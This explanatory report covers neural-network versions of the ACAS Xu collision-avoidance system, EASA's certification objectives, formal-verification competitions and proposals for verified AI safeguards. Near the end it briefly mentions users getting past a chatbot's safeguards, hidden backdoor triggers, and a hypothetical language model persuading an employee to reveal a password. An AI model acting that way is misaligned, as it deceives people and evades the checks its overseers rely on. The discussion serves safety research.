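### Whether ACAS Xu needed a neural network

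ACAS Xu would not have needed a network if it only had to return the best advisory in each state. The table that Julian and colleagues compressed has 120 million states, and three bits are enough to distinguish five advisories. A plain list of the best advisories would therefore have taken 45 MB, well below their target of 120 MB, and would have matched the table's decisions at every grid point. A decision diagram would probably have been even smaller.

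But Julian and colleagues had to keep the scores, and of the methods they tried, only the network stored them accurately enough in the available space. Decision diagrams don't meet this requirement, because they save space partly by discarding the scores.

A system with enough certified memory could store the table itself and avoid the choice. Damour and colleagues say that the table needs about 4 GB and that little memory of that size is available for aircraft. Nobody has yet shown a compressed version of ACAS Xu that runs on hardware with less memory and reproduces both the advisories and the scores exactly.

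## What does EASA ask of a neural network on board an aircraft?

A company that wanted to use a neural version of ACAS Xu in Europe would have to convince the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that the system was safe. EASA has no binding technical rules for neural networks on aircraft yet, but its guidance describes the evidence it expects. Proofs like those from Reluplex would be a small part of that evidence, which also covers the training data, the training process, the program that runs the network and the people who work with it.

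### Why DO-178C fits trained weights badly

Developers of aircraft software normally follow the standard DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). They write down what the software must do, refine these requirements until they can write code from them, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. They then test every requirement and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. If the tests never execute some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something unintended.

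Tracing code to requirements and measuring test coverage work well for hand-written logic such as that of TCAS II. An engineer can find the 35-second threshold in the code, identify the requirement behind it and test encounters on either side of it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why neither tracing nor coverage works for a neural network.

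Engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements because people cannot interpret individual weights. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and constants, and each one affects the scores in many different encounters, so no one can point to a requirement that makes a particular weight 0.31 rather than 0.29.

Code coverage fails as a measure of testing because a single test can execute all of the code. The program for an ACAS Xu network is mostly a few loops that multiply, add and apply max(0, x), and one input runs them all. That test reveals almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs, which activate different combinations of nodes.

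A score table also contains many numbers, but each one is the score of one advisory in one state, so an inspector can compare it with the published standard. EASA expects developers to follow the usual software guidance for the program that runs a network, but the existing rules lack a way to show that the network's weights are right.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw traditional aircraft development as a V. The left side goes down from the requirements for the aircraft to those for each system and then to the code, and the right side goes back up through tests at each level. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, proposed adding a second V for machine learning, which turns the diagram into a W. Their ten-month project used a neural network for landing guidance as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN)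 II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the nine steps of the W, which would apply to an ACAS Xu network as follows.

1. Requirements management. The applicant (the company seeking approval) writes down what the network must do and defines its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it must work. For ACAS Xu, the domain would include distances up to 60,760 feet, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and values of τ from 0 to 100 seconds. The requirements could include the ten Reluplex properties or agreement with the score table.
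2. Data management. The applicant collects data, checks that they are accurate and cover the domain, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. The score table makes most of this easy, because it covers the whole domain and supplies the scores. The test set is harder. Julian and colleagues measured accuracy on the grid points they had used for training, but for safety-related applications EASA wants a test set that has no points in common with the training set. The developers could calculate new scores between the grid points.
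3. Learning process management. Before training, the applicant chooses the network's shape, the loss function and the measures of success. For ACAS Xu, this would include explaining how the asymmetric loss relates to the aim of keeping the right advisory.
4. Model training. The applicant trains candidate networks, compares them on the validation set and records the results. If the developers prune a network afterwards, as Julian and colleagues tried to do, they have to assess how this changes its behaviour.
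5. Learning process verification. The applicant evaluates the chosen network on the test set and checks it against the requirements. Reluplex's proofs belong here.
6. Model implementation. The applicant turns the trained network into a program for the aircraft's computer, which may use a different kind of arithmetic from the computer that trained it.
7. Inference model verification and integration. "Inference" means running a trained network. The applicant checks that the program still behaves like the trained network and measures its memory use and running time. An ACAS Xu program may have to complete hundreds of evaluations in a second.
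8. Independent data and learning verification. The applicant confirms that the earlier checks were complete. EASA wants the performance evaluation to cover every pair of parameters in the domain. The seven variables of ACAS Xu form 21 pairs.
9. Requirements verification. The applicant tests the complete system by traditional methods. For ACAS Xu, the complete system includes the sensors, the choice between the 45 networks and the online costs.

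Developers will usually repeat some of these steps. If a network fails in step 5, they may correct the data and train it again. EASA warns that they may then need a new test set, because they have used the old one to improve the network. Retraining also invalidates earlier proofs, since these apply only to the old weights. If the ACAS Xu developers had retrained the network that violated property 8, they would have had to prove its other properties again.

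### The legal standing of the guidance

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which turns the W-shaped process into numbered objectives. EASA states that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. The paper can still affect an individual project, because EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how an applicant will handle an unusual certification question.

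Issue 02 might not allow a neural ACAS Xu at all. Aviation engineers assign each item of software or hardware a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. For networks trained on labelled examples, EASA will at first accept only applications without any level A or B items in the machine-learning component. The level of an ACAS Xu network would depend on the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, but Bak and Tran found encounters in which the network steered the ownship into a near mid-air collision, so the level could well be high. EASA also forbids lowering the level of items within the component, so adding a safety net inside the component would not lower the network's level.

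The aircraft's autonomy matters too. EASA distinguishes three levels of AI:

- at Level 1, the system assists a person, who takes the decisions and carries them out;
- at Level 2, the system can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time;
- at Level 3, the system has full authority, with a person monitoring it remotely or not involved at all.

An ACAS Xu that turned the aircraft automatically would probably be at Level 2 if a remote pilot could always override it, and at Level 3 otherwise. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) adds Level 3 and more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA released the draft on 3 June 2026, accepted comments until 12 August, and still lists it as a proposal on its consultation page.

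EASA is developing binding rules separately. On 10 November 2025, it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems EASA must take into account in aviation rules. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

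The second proposal is meant to connect this general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA's terms of reference for the work list the regulations it may amend, including those on aircrew, air traffic management and drone airspace. But the second proposal seems to be late. EASA (2026) summarised its recent AI work for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, and listed NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 but no second proposal.

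Industry is also writing a standard, called both ED-324 and ARP6983, which could eventually do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The standards organisations EUROCAE and SAE set up a joint committee for this in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 and still describes the standard as a draft. A supporting report on use cases is due in mid-2027.

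Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition of the standard covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for the most critical systems, levels A and B. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* uses the committee's earlier work to build patterns for safety arguments and applies them to ACAS Xu, which shows how an applicant might organise the evidence.

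### Generalisation: objective LM-04

Under Objective LM-04 in Issue 02, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." A network generalises well if it performs about as well on new inputs as on its training data. A generalisation bound limits how much worse it can perform on new inputs, with a stated probability that the limit holds.

One classical bound given by EASA is

gap < √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N),

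where N is the number of training points and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of points for which the model can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

The bound is of little use for an ACAS Xu network. Each network has about 2.67 million training points, a forty-fifth of the table's 120 million. The VC dimension of a deep ReLU network can be much higher than its number of weights and constants, which is 13,305 here. Even if the VC dimension were only 13,305, the gap could be up to 0.17 with δ at one in a million. A network that chose the wrong advisory at 3% of its training points might choose wrongly in as many as 20% of new situations. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

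EASA suggests using a large test set in the meantime, because the resulting error bound does not depend on the network's complexity. With a million independent test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate at most 0.3 percentage points above the measured rate, with 99.9999% confidence. But the test inputs must be as varied as real encounters and occur in the same proportions, which a regular grid does not ensure. The margin also allows up to three more errors per thousand advisories than measured, so the bound cannot rule out rare but dangerous errors.

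### Requirements: objectives LM-10 and IMP-11

LM-10 requires the applicant to "perform requirements-based verification of the trained model behaviour". EASA recommends tests, with an analysis showing that they cover every requirement. A proof would be stronger evidence than tests, but the applicant has to show where the proved property comes from. Damour and colleagues' objection to the ten Reluplex properties implies that an applicant who proved all ten might still have left many requirements of the ACAS Xu standard unchecked.

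IMP-11 concerns the network's behaviour "when integrated into the AI/ML constituent". The constituent is the network plus the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. For ACAS Xu, this includes the code that rescales distances and angles and picks the lowest score. EASA considers requirements-based tests necessary here, and a proof about the weights cannot replace them. It wants the tests run on the aircraft's own computer, with realistic connections to the sensors.

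### Stability and robustness: objectives LM-12 and LM-13

EASA uses "robustness" differently from the researchers who verified ACAS Xu, and its term "stability" is closer to what Katz and colleagues call local robustness. Objective LM-12 requires the applicant to verify stability across the whole operational design domain. The size of the input changes should reflect real conditions, such as the aircraft's sensor errors. Katz and colleagues checked local robustness at only five points, which would not meet this objective.

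LM-13 covers robustness "in adverse conditions". The applicant should test unusual inputs within the domain, inputs outside it, and adversarial inputs, which are designed to make the network fail. EASA calls formal methods (mathematical verification) "promising" for this purpose but says they seem "limited to local evaluations". It suggests using them to find adversarial inputs to add to the training data.

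That assessment was already too pessimistic for very small networks, as Julian and Kochenderfer's 2019 analysis of the whole HCAS and VCAS input ranges shows. It is more accurate for the larger ACAS Xu networks, since most of the successful proofs cover small regions.

EASA relies more on formal methods for IMP-06, under which the applicant verifies that turning the trained network into a program has not damaged its properties. Issue 02 says this will probably require special methods, such as formal ones. A proof from Reluplex or most later tools would also need an argument about the program's rounding errors.

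### How the ACAS Xu evidence fits the objectives

Researchers have produced three main kinds of evidence about these networks: proofs about a single run of a network, closed-loop proofs about how the aircraft move, and safety nets that use stored table entries to correct the network. EASA has not published an assessment of how this evidence would count for ACAS Xu, so the following is inferred from its objectives.

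| Objective | Proof about a single run | Closed-loop proof | Safety net |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04, generalisation | covers new inputs in the proved regions, but gives no overall error rate | does not give an error rate | leaves no new inputs if the system rounds every state to the grid |
| LM-10, requirements for the trained network | yes, for requirements about one advisory at a time | only if the requirement concerns a whole encounter | yes, if the requirement is to match the table's advisory |
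| LM-12, stability | around the chosen points | partly, if the model includes sensor errors | no |
| LM-13, adverse conditions | helps to find adversarial inputs | partly, for example for pilot delay | no |
| IMP-06, properties of the final program | only with an argument about rounding | only with an argument about rounding | yes at the grid points, if the check runs on the aircraft's computer |
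| IMP-11, integrated component | no, tests are necessary | no, tests are necessary | no, tests are necessary |
| DA-10, requirements in the complete system | no | partly, within the assumptions about flight | no |

A safety net does well on generalisation if the system rounds every state to a grid point, as in Christensen and colleagues' design, because developers can check every input the network will ever receive. They could even run this check on the flight hardware. At the speed that Boniol and colleagues measured on their slowest board, running the networks at all 449 million grid points of the newer ACAS Xu tables would take less than three days. This would also reveal any advisory changed by rounding errors in the arithmetic.

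The same design does not improve stability. A sensor error of a few feet can move the aircraft into the next grid cell, where the table may give a different advisory. Copying the table exactly therefore preserves the instability.

Closed-loop analysis is the only one of the three that directly addresses whether aircraft stay apart. It would be the most awkward for an applicant using the 2017 networks, because Bak and Tran's counterexamples show that those networks violate the most obvious safety requirement. The VCAS and HCAS proofs are more encouraging, but an applicant would have to justify their assumptions about pilots, sensors and intruders.

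None of the three shows that the score table is right. EASA has extra objectives for surrogate models, which imitate a more detailed model that takes a lot of computation to run. EASA mainly has engineering simulations in mind, but an ACAS Xu network has much in common with a surrogate model. SU-01 requires the applicant to establish how accurate the original model is, and SU-02 requires the applicant to deal with the additional uncertainty that the imitation introduces. If EASA applied SU-01 to ACAS Xu, the applicant could not simply treat the table as correct. EASA also warns that sudden jumps in the original model can cause problems, as the COC penalty did for Julian and colleagues.

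The applicant must also show that the training process is reproducible and that small changes in the training data do not lead to a very different network. The finished system must monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain, record enough data for accident investigators and indicate how confident it is in its output. The ACAS Xu scores rank the advisories, but they are not probabilities that the advice is correct. A proof about a network cannot meet Issue 02's objectives on security, ethics and how people work with the system.

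### EASA's research projects: MLEAP and ForMuLA

EASA has looked for practical ways to meet its own objectives, partly by using ACAS Xu as a test case. With European Union funding, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which ended in May 2024. Its final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the contractors' opinions and does not commit EASA.

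The project studied data quality, generalisation and robustness in three applications.

| Application | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control speech | transcribe controllers' spoken instructions | 10% word error rate |
| Aircraft inspection | find dents and lightning damage in images | 95% accuracy |
| ACAS Xu | reproduce the lookup tables | a complete fit |

Of the three applications, ACAS Xu has the strictest target, but it is also the only one with a known right answer for every entry. The team analysed several existing networks. Across the three applications, it used data and models from Airbus projects and open sources, and compared the two.

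For data quality, the team tested methods for measuring completeness and representativeness. Completeness means that the data leave no gaps in the domain, and representativeness means that situations occur in the right proportions. The team tried each method first on a small practice data set, then on a larger one that it knew well, and finally on the aviation applications. ACAS Xu represented low-dimensional tabular data, in contrast to images and speech.

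In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues identify more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and report that no method they tested could isolate even a few of them. For tables and images, the methods gave useful but "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret. They gave no helpful results for speech data.

ACAS Xu shows why expert judgement is hard to avoid even with simple data. One method in Issue 02 divides the input space into boxes and counts the data points in each. If the boxes are no smaller than the grid spacing, a regular grid fills them evenly and does well on this count, even when its points are too far apart where the advisory changes quickly or dangerous encounters are too rare in the data.

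Belkacem and colleagues found that some of the proposed generalisation bounds can be misleading as well as loose. Networks with better values on certain bounds based on the size of their weights tend to generalise worse. An applicant who used such a bound to choose between two ACAS Xu networks could pick the one that generalises worse.

A smaller project, ForMuLA (2023), dealt with formal methods directly. EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace studied a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error is less urgent than a wrong turn in flight. The partners used formal methods, supported by statistics, to check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They concluded that formal methods can help meet several of the objectives in EASA's concept paper, but that the tools need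 to handle larger networks. MLEAP then used the results in its work on robustness.

### Certification in Europe and the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects instead of a general framework. Applicants use the existing rules as far as possible and agree on any new kinds of evidence with the FAA in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace project in which a small neural network replaces a slower algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is only level D. The FAA has approved an issue paper that sets out how Collins can show compliance and does not relax the requirements for the neural network. The agency is wary of ED-324's emphasis on the development process and wants more evidence about the finished network, such as its expected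 error and its sensitivity to small input changes. Proofs about a network's outputs would fit this approach well. But *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report that names collision avoidance as a promising use, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

No neural version of ACAS Xu appears to have been certified in Europe or the United States. MLEAP used ACAS Xu only for research, and even the standardised, table-based system had not been approved for European airspace as of April 2025. A neural version would need all the evidence required for the table-based system, plus evidence that using a network has not made the system worse. If the safety assessment put the network at level A or B, EASA's current guidance would exclude it, however many properties the applicant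 had proved.

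## Why could these networks be verified, and what separates them from general-purpose models?

The ACAS Xu networks are small and take only five numbers as input, so a solver can finish the calculation needed to verify them. Verification also requires a numerical definition of a bad outcome, which people can write for collision avoidance. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have neither advantage. More computing power could make up for their larger size and inputs, but it would not provide the missing definition.

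### What each feature contributes

| Feature of ACAS Xu | How it helps the computation | How it helps the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Five bounded inputs | a solver can cover the input range with a manageable number of boxes | each input is a physical quantity, so a few ranges describe a situation |
| 300 ReLUs | there are few nodes to split on, and each is linear after a split | – |
| Five outputs | a violation takes only a few comparisons between scores | each output has one fixed meaning, such as a turn of 3 degrees per second |
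| Fixed weights | the solver analyses one known function | – |
| Complete score table | developers can check every grid point by running the network | it gives a reference answer at every grid point |
| Physics of flight | short equations predict where the aircraft will be | a distance in feet defines a near mid-air collision |

Verification is easier when a network has few inputs and its task has a precise definition of correct behaviour, but some tasks have only one of these. A network the size of an ACAS Xu network that took five numbers about a loan applicant would be just as easy to analyse. A solver could prove that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, but no equation defines which applicants should get a loan. For a network that lands an aircraft by camera, physics defines a crash well enough, but the inputs are thousands of pixel values, which makes the network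 harder to analyse.

The ACAS Xu inputs have physical meanings, which makes properties easier to specify. An engineer can express "directly ahead" by limiting one angle to a few degrees either side of zero. No set of pixel ranges expresses "a pedestrian ahead", because pedestrians differ in position, clothing and lighting. Researchers who verify image networks therefore usually check whether small changes to one photograph can alter the network's answer.

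Fixed weights distinguish ACAS Xu less than its other features do, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release too. But a language model's answer depends on the conversation so far and on any documents or search results it receives, and it usually picks its words partly at random. An ACAS Xu network always gives the same scores for the same five numbers. Past events matter only through the previous advisory, which is used to choose the network.

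The table and the physics support different specifications: the table says which advisory to give, and the physics says which outcome to avoid.

### Dividing the input space

Suppose a solver cuts the range of every input into the same number of equal parts and examines each resulting box separately. The number of boxes is the number of parts per input raised to the power of the number of inputs.

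| Inputs | Boxes if each range is halved | Boxes if each range is cut into ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 10^30 |
| 3,072 | about 6 × 10^924 | 10^3,072 |

The last row is a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Halving the range of each value once produces far more boxes than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

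Real solvers cut a box only where their bounds on the output are too loose, so they need fewer boxes than this. Cutting works well with five inputs, because five cuts, one per input, halve every side of a box. With 3,072 inputs, five cuts leave at least 3,067 sides as wide as before, and the bounds hardly improve.

For images, the tools therefore split on ReLUs instead. This works best in a small region, where the bounds determine whether most ReLUs are active or inactive before any splitting. A typical property lets each colour value rise or fall by one step out of 255. For a 32-by-32 image, this region covers about one part in 10^6,468 of all possible inputs. That fraction understates the proof's useful coverage, because most other inputs are meaningless noise, but each proof still covers only close variants of one picture.

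### How far the tools reach

The verification competition had 25 sets of problems in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and 30 in 2026. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α-β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. That does not mean it could verify 94% of the networks people use, because the tools' developers vote on which problem sets go into the main part, and several of them also propose sets. Each set's total running time is also capped, usually at six hours.

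Ladner and colleagues list the size of each network and the property to prove. The selection below shows how the two are related.

| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Property | Solved by α-β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | the output stays on one side of a given number, over the whole input range | 32 of 32 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | safety conditions hold in every state | 12 of 12 |
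| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | changes to one or more pixels do not alter the label | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small changes to the image do not alter the label | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | small changes to the image do not alter the label | 123 of 200 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is the largest network in the competition, with about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, and α-β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The vision transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16, but the same tool left 77 of their 200 instances unsolved.

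The tools proved properties over a network's whole input range only when the network had a handful of inputs. For networks with thousands of inputs, the properties cover only inputs close to a single image. Other sets of properties include limits on a network's prediction error and statements that a larger input always gives a larger output.

Verifiers often run out of time on image networks, even those trained to be easy to verify. One new set of instances in 2026 came from six such networks. Before the competition, its proposer ran α-β-CROWN on 60,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it timed out on 2,994 of them. Of the 60 instances used in the competition, 18 were deliberately chosen from these timeouts, and α-β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

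Training a network to resist changes to its input also limits its accuracy. The most accurate of the six networks labelled 85% of its test images correctly, and α-β-CROWN proved that the correct label was stable for 60%. When the allowed changes were four times as large, similar networks labelled about 57% correctly, and the correct label was proved stable for about 35%.

Three networks that recognise traffic signs use only +1 and −1 as weights. No tool proved any property of these networks, though α-β-CROWN found violations in 36 of their 45 instances.

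Progress on harder problems is slow. Kaulen and colleagues describe an improvement to α-β-CROWN that more than halved the running time on some controller problems, but if every split doubles the work, a program that is twice as fast can make only one more split in the same time. NNV offers a statistical alternative for larger networks and inputs, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Transformers

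Current language models are transformers, and they use attention, which is part of what makes the small vision transformers hard to verify. Attention gives each part of the input a score, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of values computed from those parts. The conversion, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Like the sigmoid, softmax is curved, and splitting it into cases cannot make it linear. Attention also multiplies the weights by the values, both of which depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network multiplies its inputs only by constants.

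Suppose attention takes a weighted average of the values 10 and 0, and each value's score can be anything from 0 to 1. A crude method that bounds the numerator and denominator of that average separately gives a range of 1.8 to 13.6, even though the average can't exceed 10. The exact range, 2.7 to 7.3, is easy to find because raising a given score always moves the average in the same direction, so the extremes occur when each score is at one end of its range.

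Several recent papers have tried to tighten the bounds. *Vertex-Softmax*, published in May 2026, does this by optimising this step exactly, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* followed in November 2026. Exact bounds on one step do not make the final answer exact, because the scores and values in different layers depend on one another and errors accumulate.

The transformers in the competition are far simpler than those in practical use. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, and their developers replaced one standard operation with another that is easier to verify. The models label about 60% of their test images correctly.

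The ACT tool received credit for proving all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than α-β-CROWN. This result needs caution because the set's proposers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. On a different set, ACT lost points on seven of the eight false properties.

### Language models

One set in the competition does concern language. It is for checking filters that recognise certain questions, such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden nodes then classifies. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The property to be verified is that the network labels every point in the box correctly.

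α-β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 instances, of which 418 hold and 662 fail. Even when the property holds, the proof covers only the small network. The language model that produces the 30 numbers is outside it, and a new rewording may land outside the box.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) proved a different kind of result, bounding the probability that a state-of-the-art language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates. The possible answers form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. With 50,000 possible tokens and answers 100 tokens long, the tree has about 10^470 branches, too many to examine individually.

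Sampling can limit how likely a model is to give a harmful answer, but it leaves open whether the model would ever give one. If 1,000 randomly sampled answers are all harmless, the standard formula that Nazeri and colleagues use puts the probability of a harmful answer between 0 and 0.53%, with 99% confidence.

Nazeri and colleagues raise the lower limit by searching the tree for harmful answers. They first compare the model's internal activity when it processes harmful and harmless answers, then use the difference to steer the search. For each harmful answer they find, they calculate how likely the original, unsteered model is to give it. If they find two, with probabilities of 0.0010 and 0.0004, the total probability of harm must be at least 0.0014. This limit is still valid if the steering is poor, though it will be lower.

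This result resembles a SAT answer more than an UNSAT one. It proves a lower bound on how often the model gives harmful answers, but a low value isn't evidence of safety, because the search may have missed most of the harmful branches. A guarantee of safety needs an upper bound, and theirs still comes from sampling. The result also covers only one prompt.

"Harmful" here means labeled as harmful by a separate judge, which can be a list of forbidden words, another neural network or a person. Nazeri and colleagues also assume that an answer stays harmful once it has become harmful, and they compare this to a robot that has hit an obstacle. The assumption suits text less well than robots, because a later sentence can show that an alarming passage was a quotation or a warning.

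Other researchers are looking for descriptions of language models that are easier to analyze. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, an established method for testing logical statements about systems that move between states, to a bounded part of a model's output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) is an attempt to relate kinds of transformer to weighted automata, simpler machines that read a sequence of symbols and assign it a number. Neither approach defines what counts as a good answer.

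### The missing specification

Even if a computer could verify any network instantly, it would be much harder to decide what to check in a chatbot than in ACAS Xu. An engineer working on ACAS Xu would first check whether any encounter within the system's range can end with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so a formal definition would need a detailed model of it. The developer could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

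The text of a general-purpose model's answer is often not enough to determine whether the answer will cause harm. The same explanation of how to open a lock can help a locksmith's apprentice, a tenant who has lost a key, or a burglar. A program that deletes old files may be harmless until another system runs it on the wrong disk. Because the output is identical in the harmless and harmful cases, a proof about the output cannot distinguish them.

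More computing power could not fill in a table of right answers for open-ended requests either, because they have no agreed list of outcomes or penalties. Even the ACAS Xu table depended on penalties that people had chosen. Developers can try to learn people's preferences from examples, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data fit many different sets of preferences. Developers can also use a simpler measure in place of harm, but it may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it.

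Some useful requirements for a general-purpose model are easy to write down, such as that an answer must not contain a stored password or must follow a certain file format. Like the ten ACAS Xu properties, these requirements cover only a small part of what people want from the system.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that a general system would face a limit even with a precise definition of safety. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can meet all three definitions. But the definitions are very strict. Aviation rules allow a small probability of failure, and a system can be useful without matching people at everything, so the theorem does not rule out proofs of more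 modest properties.

### The case for verified safeguards

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the Reluplex co-author Clark Barrett, propose to build guarantees around an AI system from three components:

- a world model, which predicts how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

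The closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu already used the equations of motion as the world model, the 500-foot limit as the specification, and a reachability program as the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this arrangement to far more capable systems. The AI could remain impossible to interpret, because the verifier would have to approve any output before it affects the world. They argue that testing alone is inadequate for dangerous systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also give a model a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find by testing.

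The main objection concerns the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no near-complete set of symbolic rules. Even with them, a prover would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are rarely available outside controlled settings. ACAS Xu avoids most of this difficulty because a few equations describe an aircraft well enough for a one-minute encounter, but the HCAS proof still failed when the turn rates varied slightly.

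One reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier can check every case. ACAS Xu researchers did something similar when they allowed a range of pilot accelerations. But a cautious model of human behaviour may include so many possibilities that the verifier rejects nearly everything.

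They also give a simple formula for how model errors weaken a guarantee. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 94% over 60 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Long-running systems would therefore need extremely accurate models or guarantees renewed at short intervals.

Another reply, though a weak argument for a guarantee, is that accurate world models must be possible because an AI would need one to carry out complicated, dangerous plans. Such an AI needs to predict well enough for one plan to succeed, but a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan. People would also have to be able to check the world model, and the AI's own might be far too complex for that.

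Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can then challenge them, as EASA could challenge the assumptions about pilots in a closed-loop proof. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and a proof based on a poor model could inspire too much confidence.

### Small verified components

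The proposal is more convincing for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in certain places or for a limited time. A developer could verify such a component without analysing the AI.

The difficulty depends on how the requirement is worded. A synthesiser could refuse any order that contains a sequence on a fixed list. Checking this only requires comparing letters, but someone might alter a listed sequence without removing its harmful effect. Refusing any sequence that could cause disease would require a model of how sequences affect the body. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critique published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the biology needed for such ambitions to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

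A verified component also limits only the hazards that pass through it. The synthesiser cannot stop anyone from using a different machine. If a language model persuades an employee to reveal a password, it can log in with valid credentials even though the proof about the login program is still correct. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

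Blocking an action is not always safe. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The ACAS Xu safety net already has a backup in the table's stored advisories, but for most other systems a developer would have to design and verify one.

### Checking the product instead of the model

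In some tasks, people can check a model's output without understanding how the model works. For example, a language model might translate a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The original program can serve as the specification, much as the score table does for an ACAS Xu network. If the model also supplies a proof that both programs give the same result for every permitted input, a separate program can check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. The proof's validity does not depend on whether the model has billions of parameters or guessed most of the steps.

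This avoids the problem of scale, because the checker examines one program rather than the network that wrote it. It also fits the way developers already use language models. The AI-written verification tool Vibecheck is an obvious candidate, because it is easy to state its most important requirement, which is that no violation exists whenever it returns UNSAT.

The specification can still be wrong or incomplete. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. In the C-to-Rust example, a translation that is provably equivalent to the original would also contain the original's mistakes.

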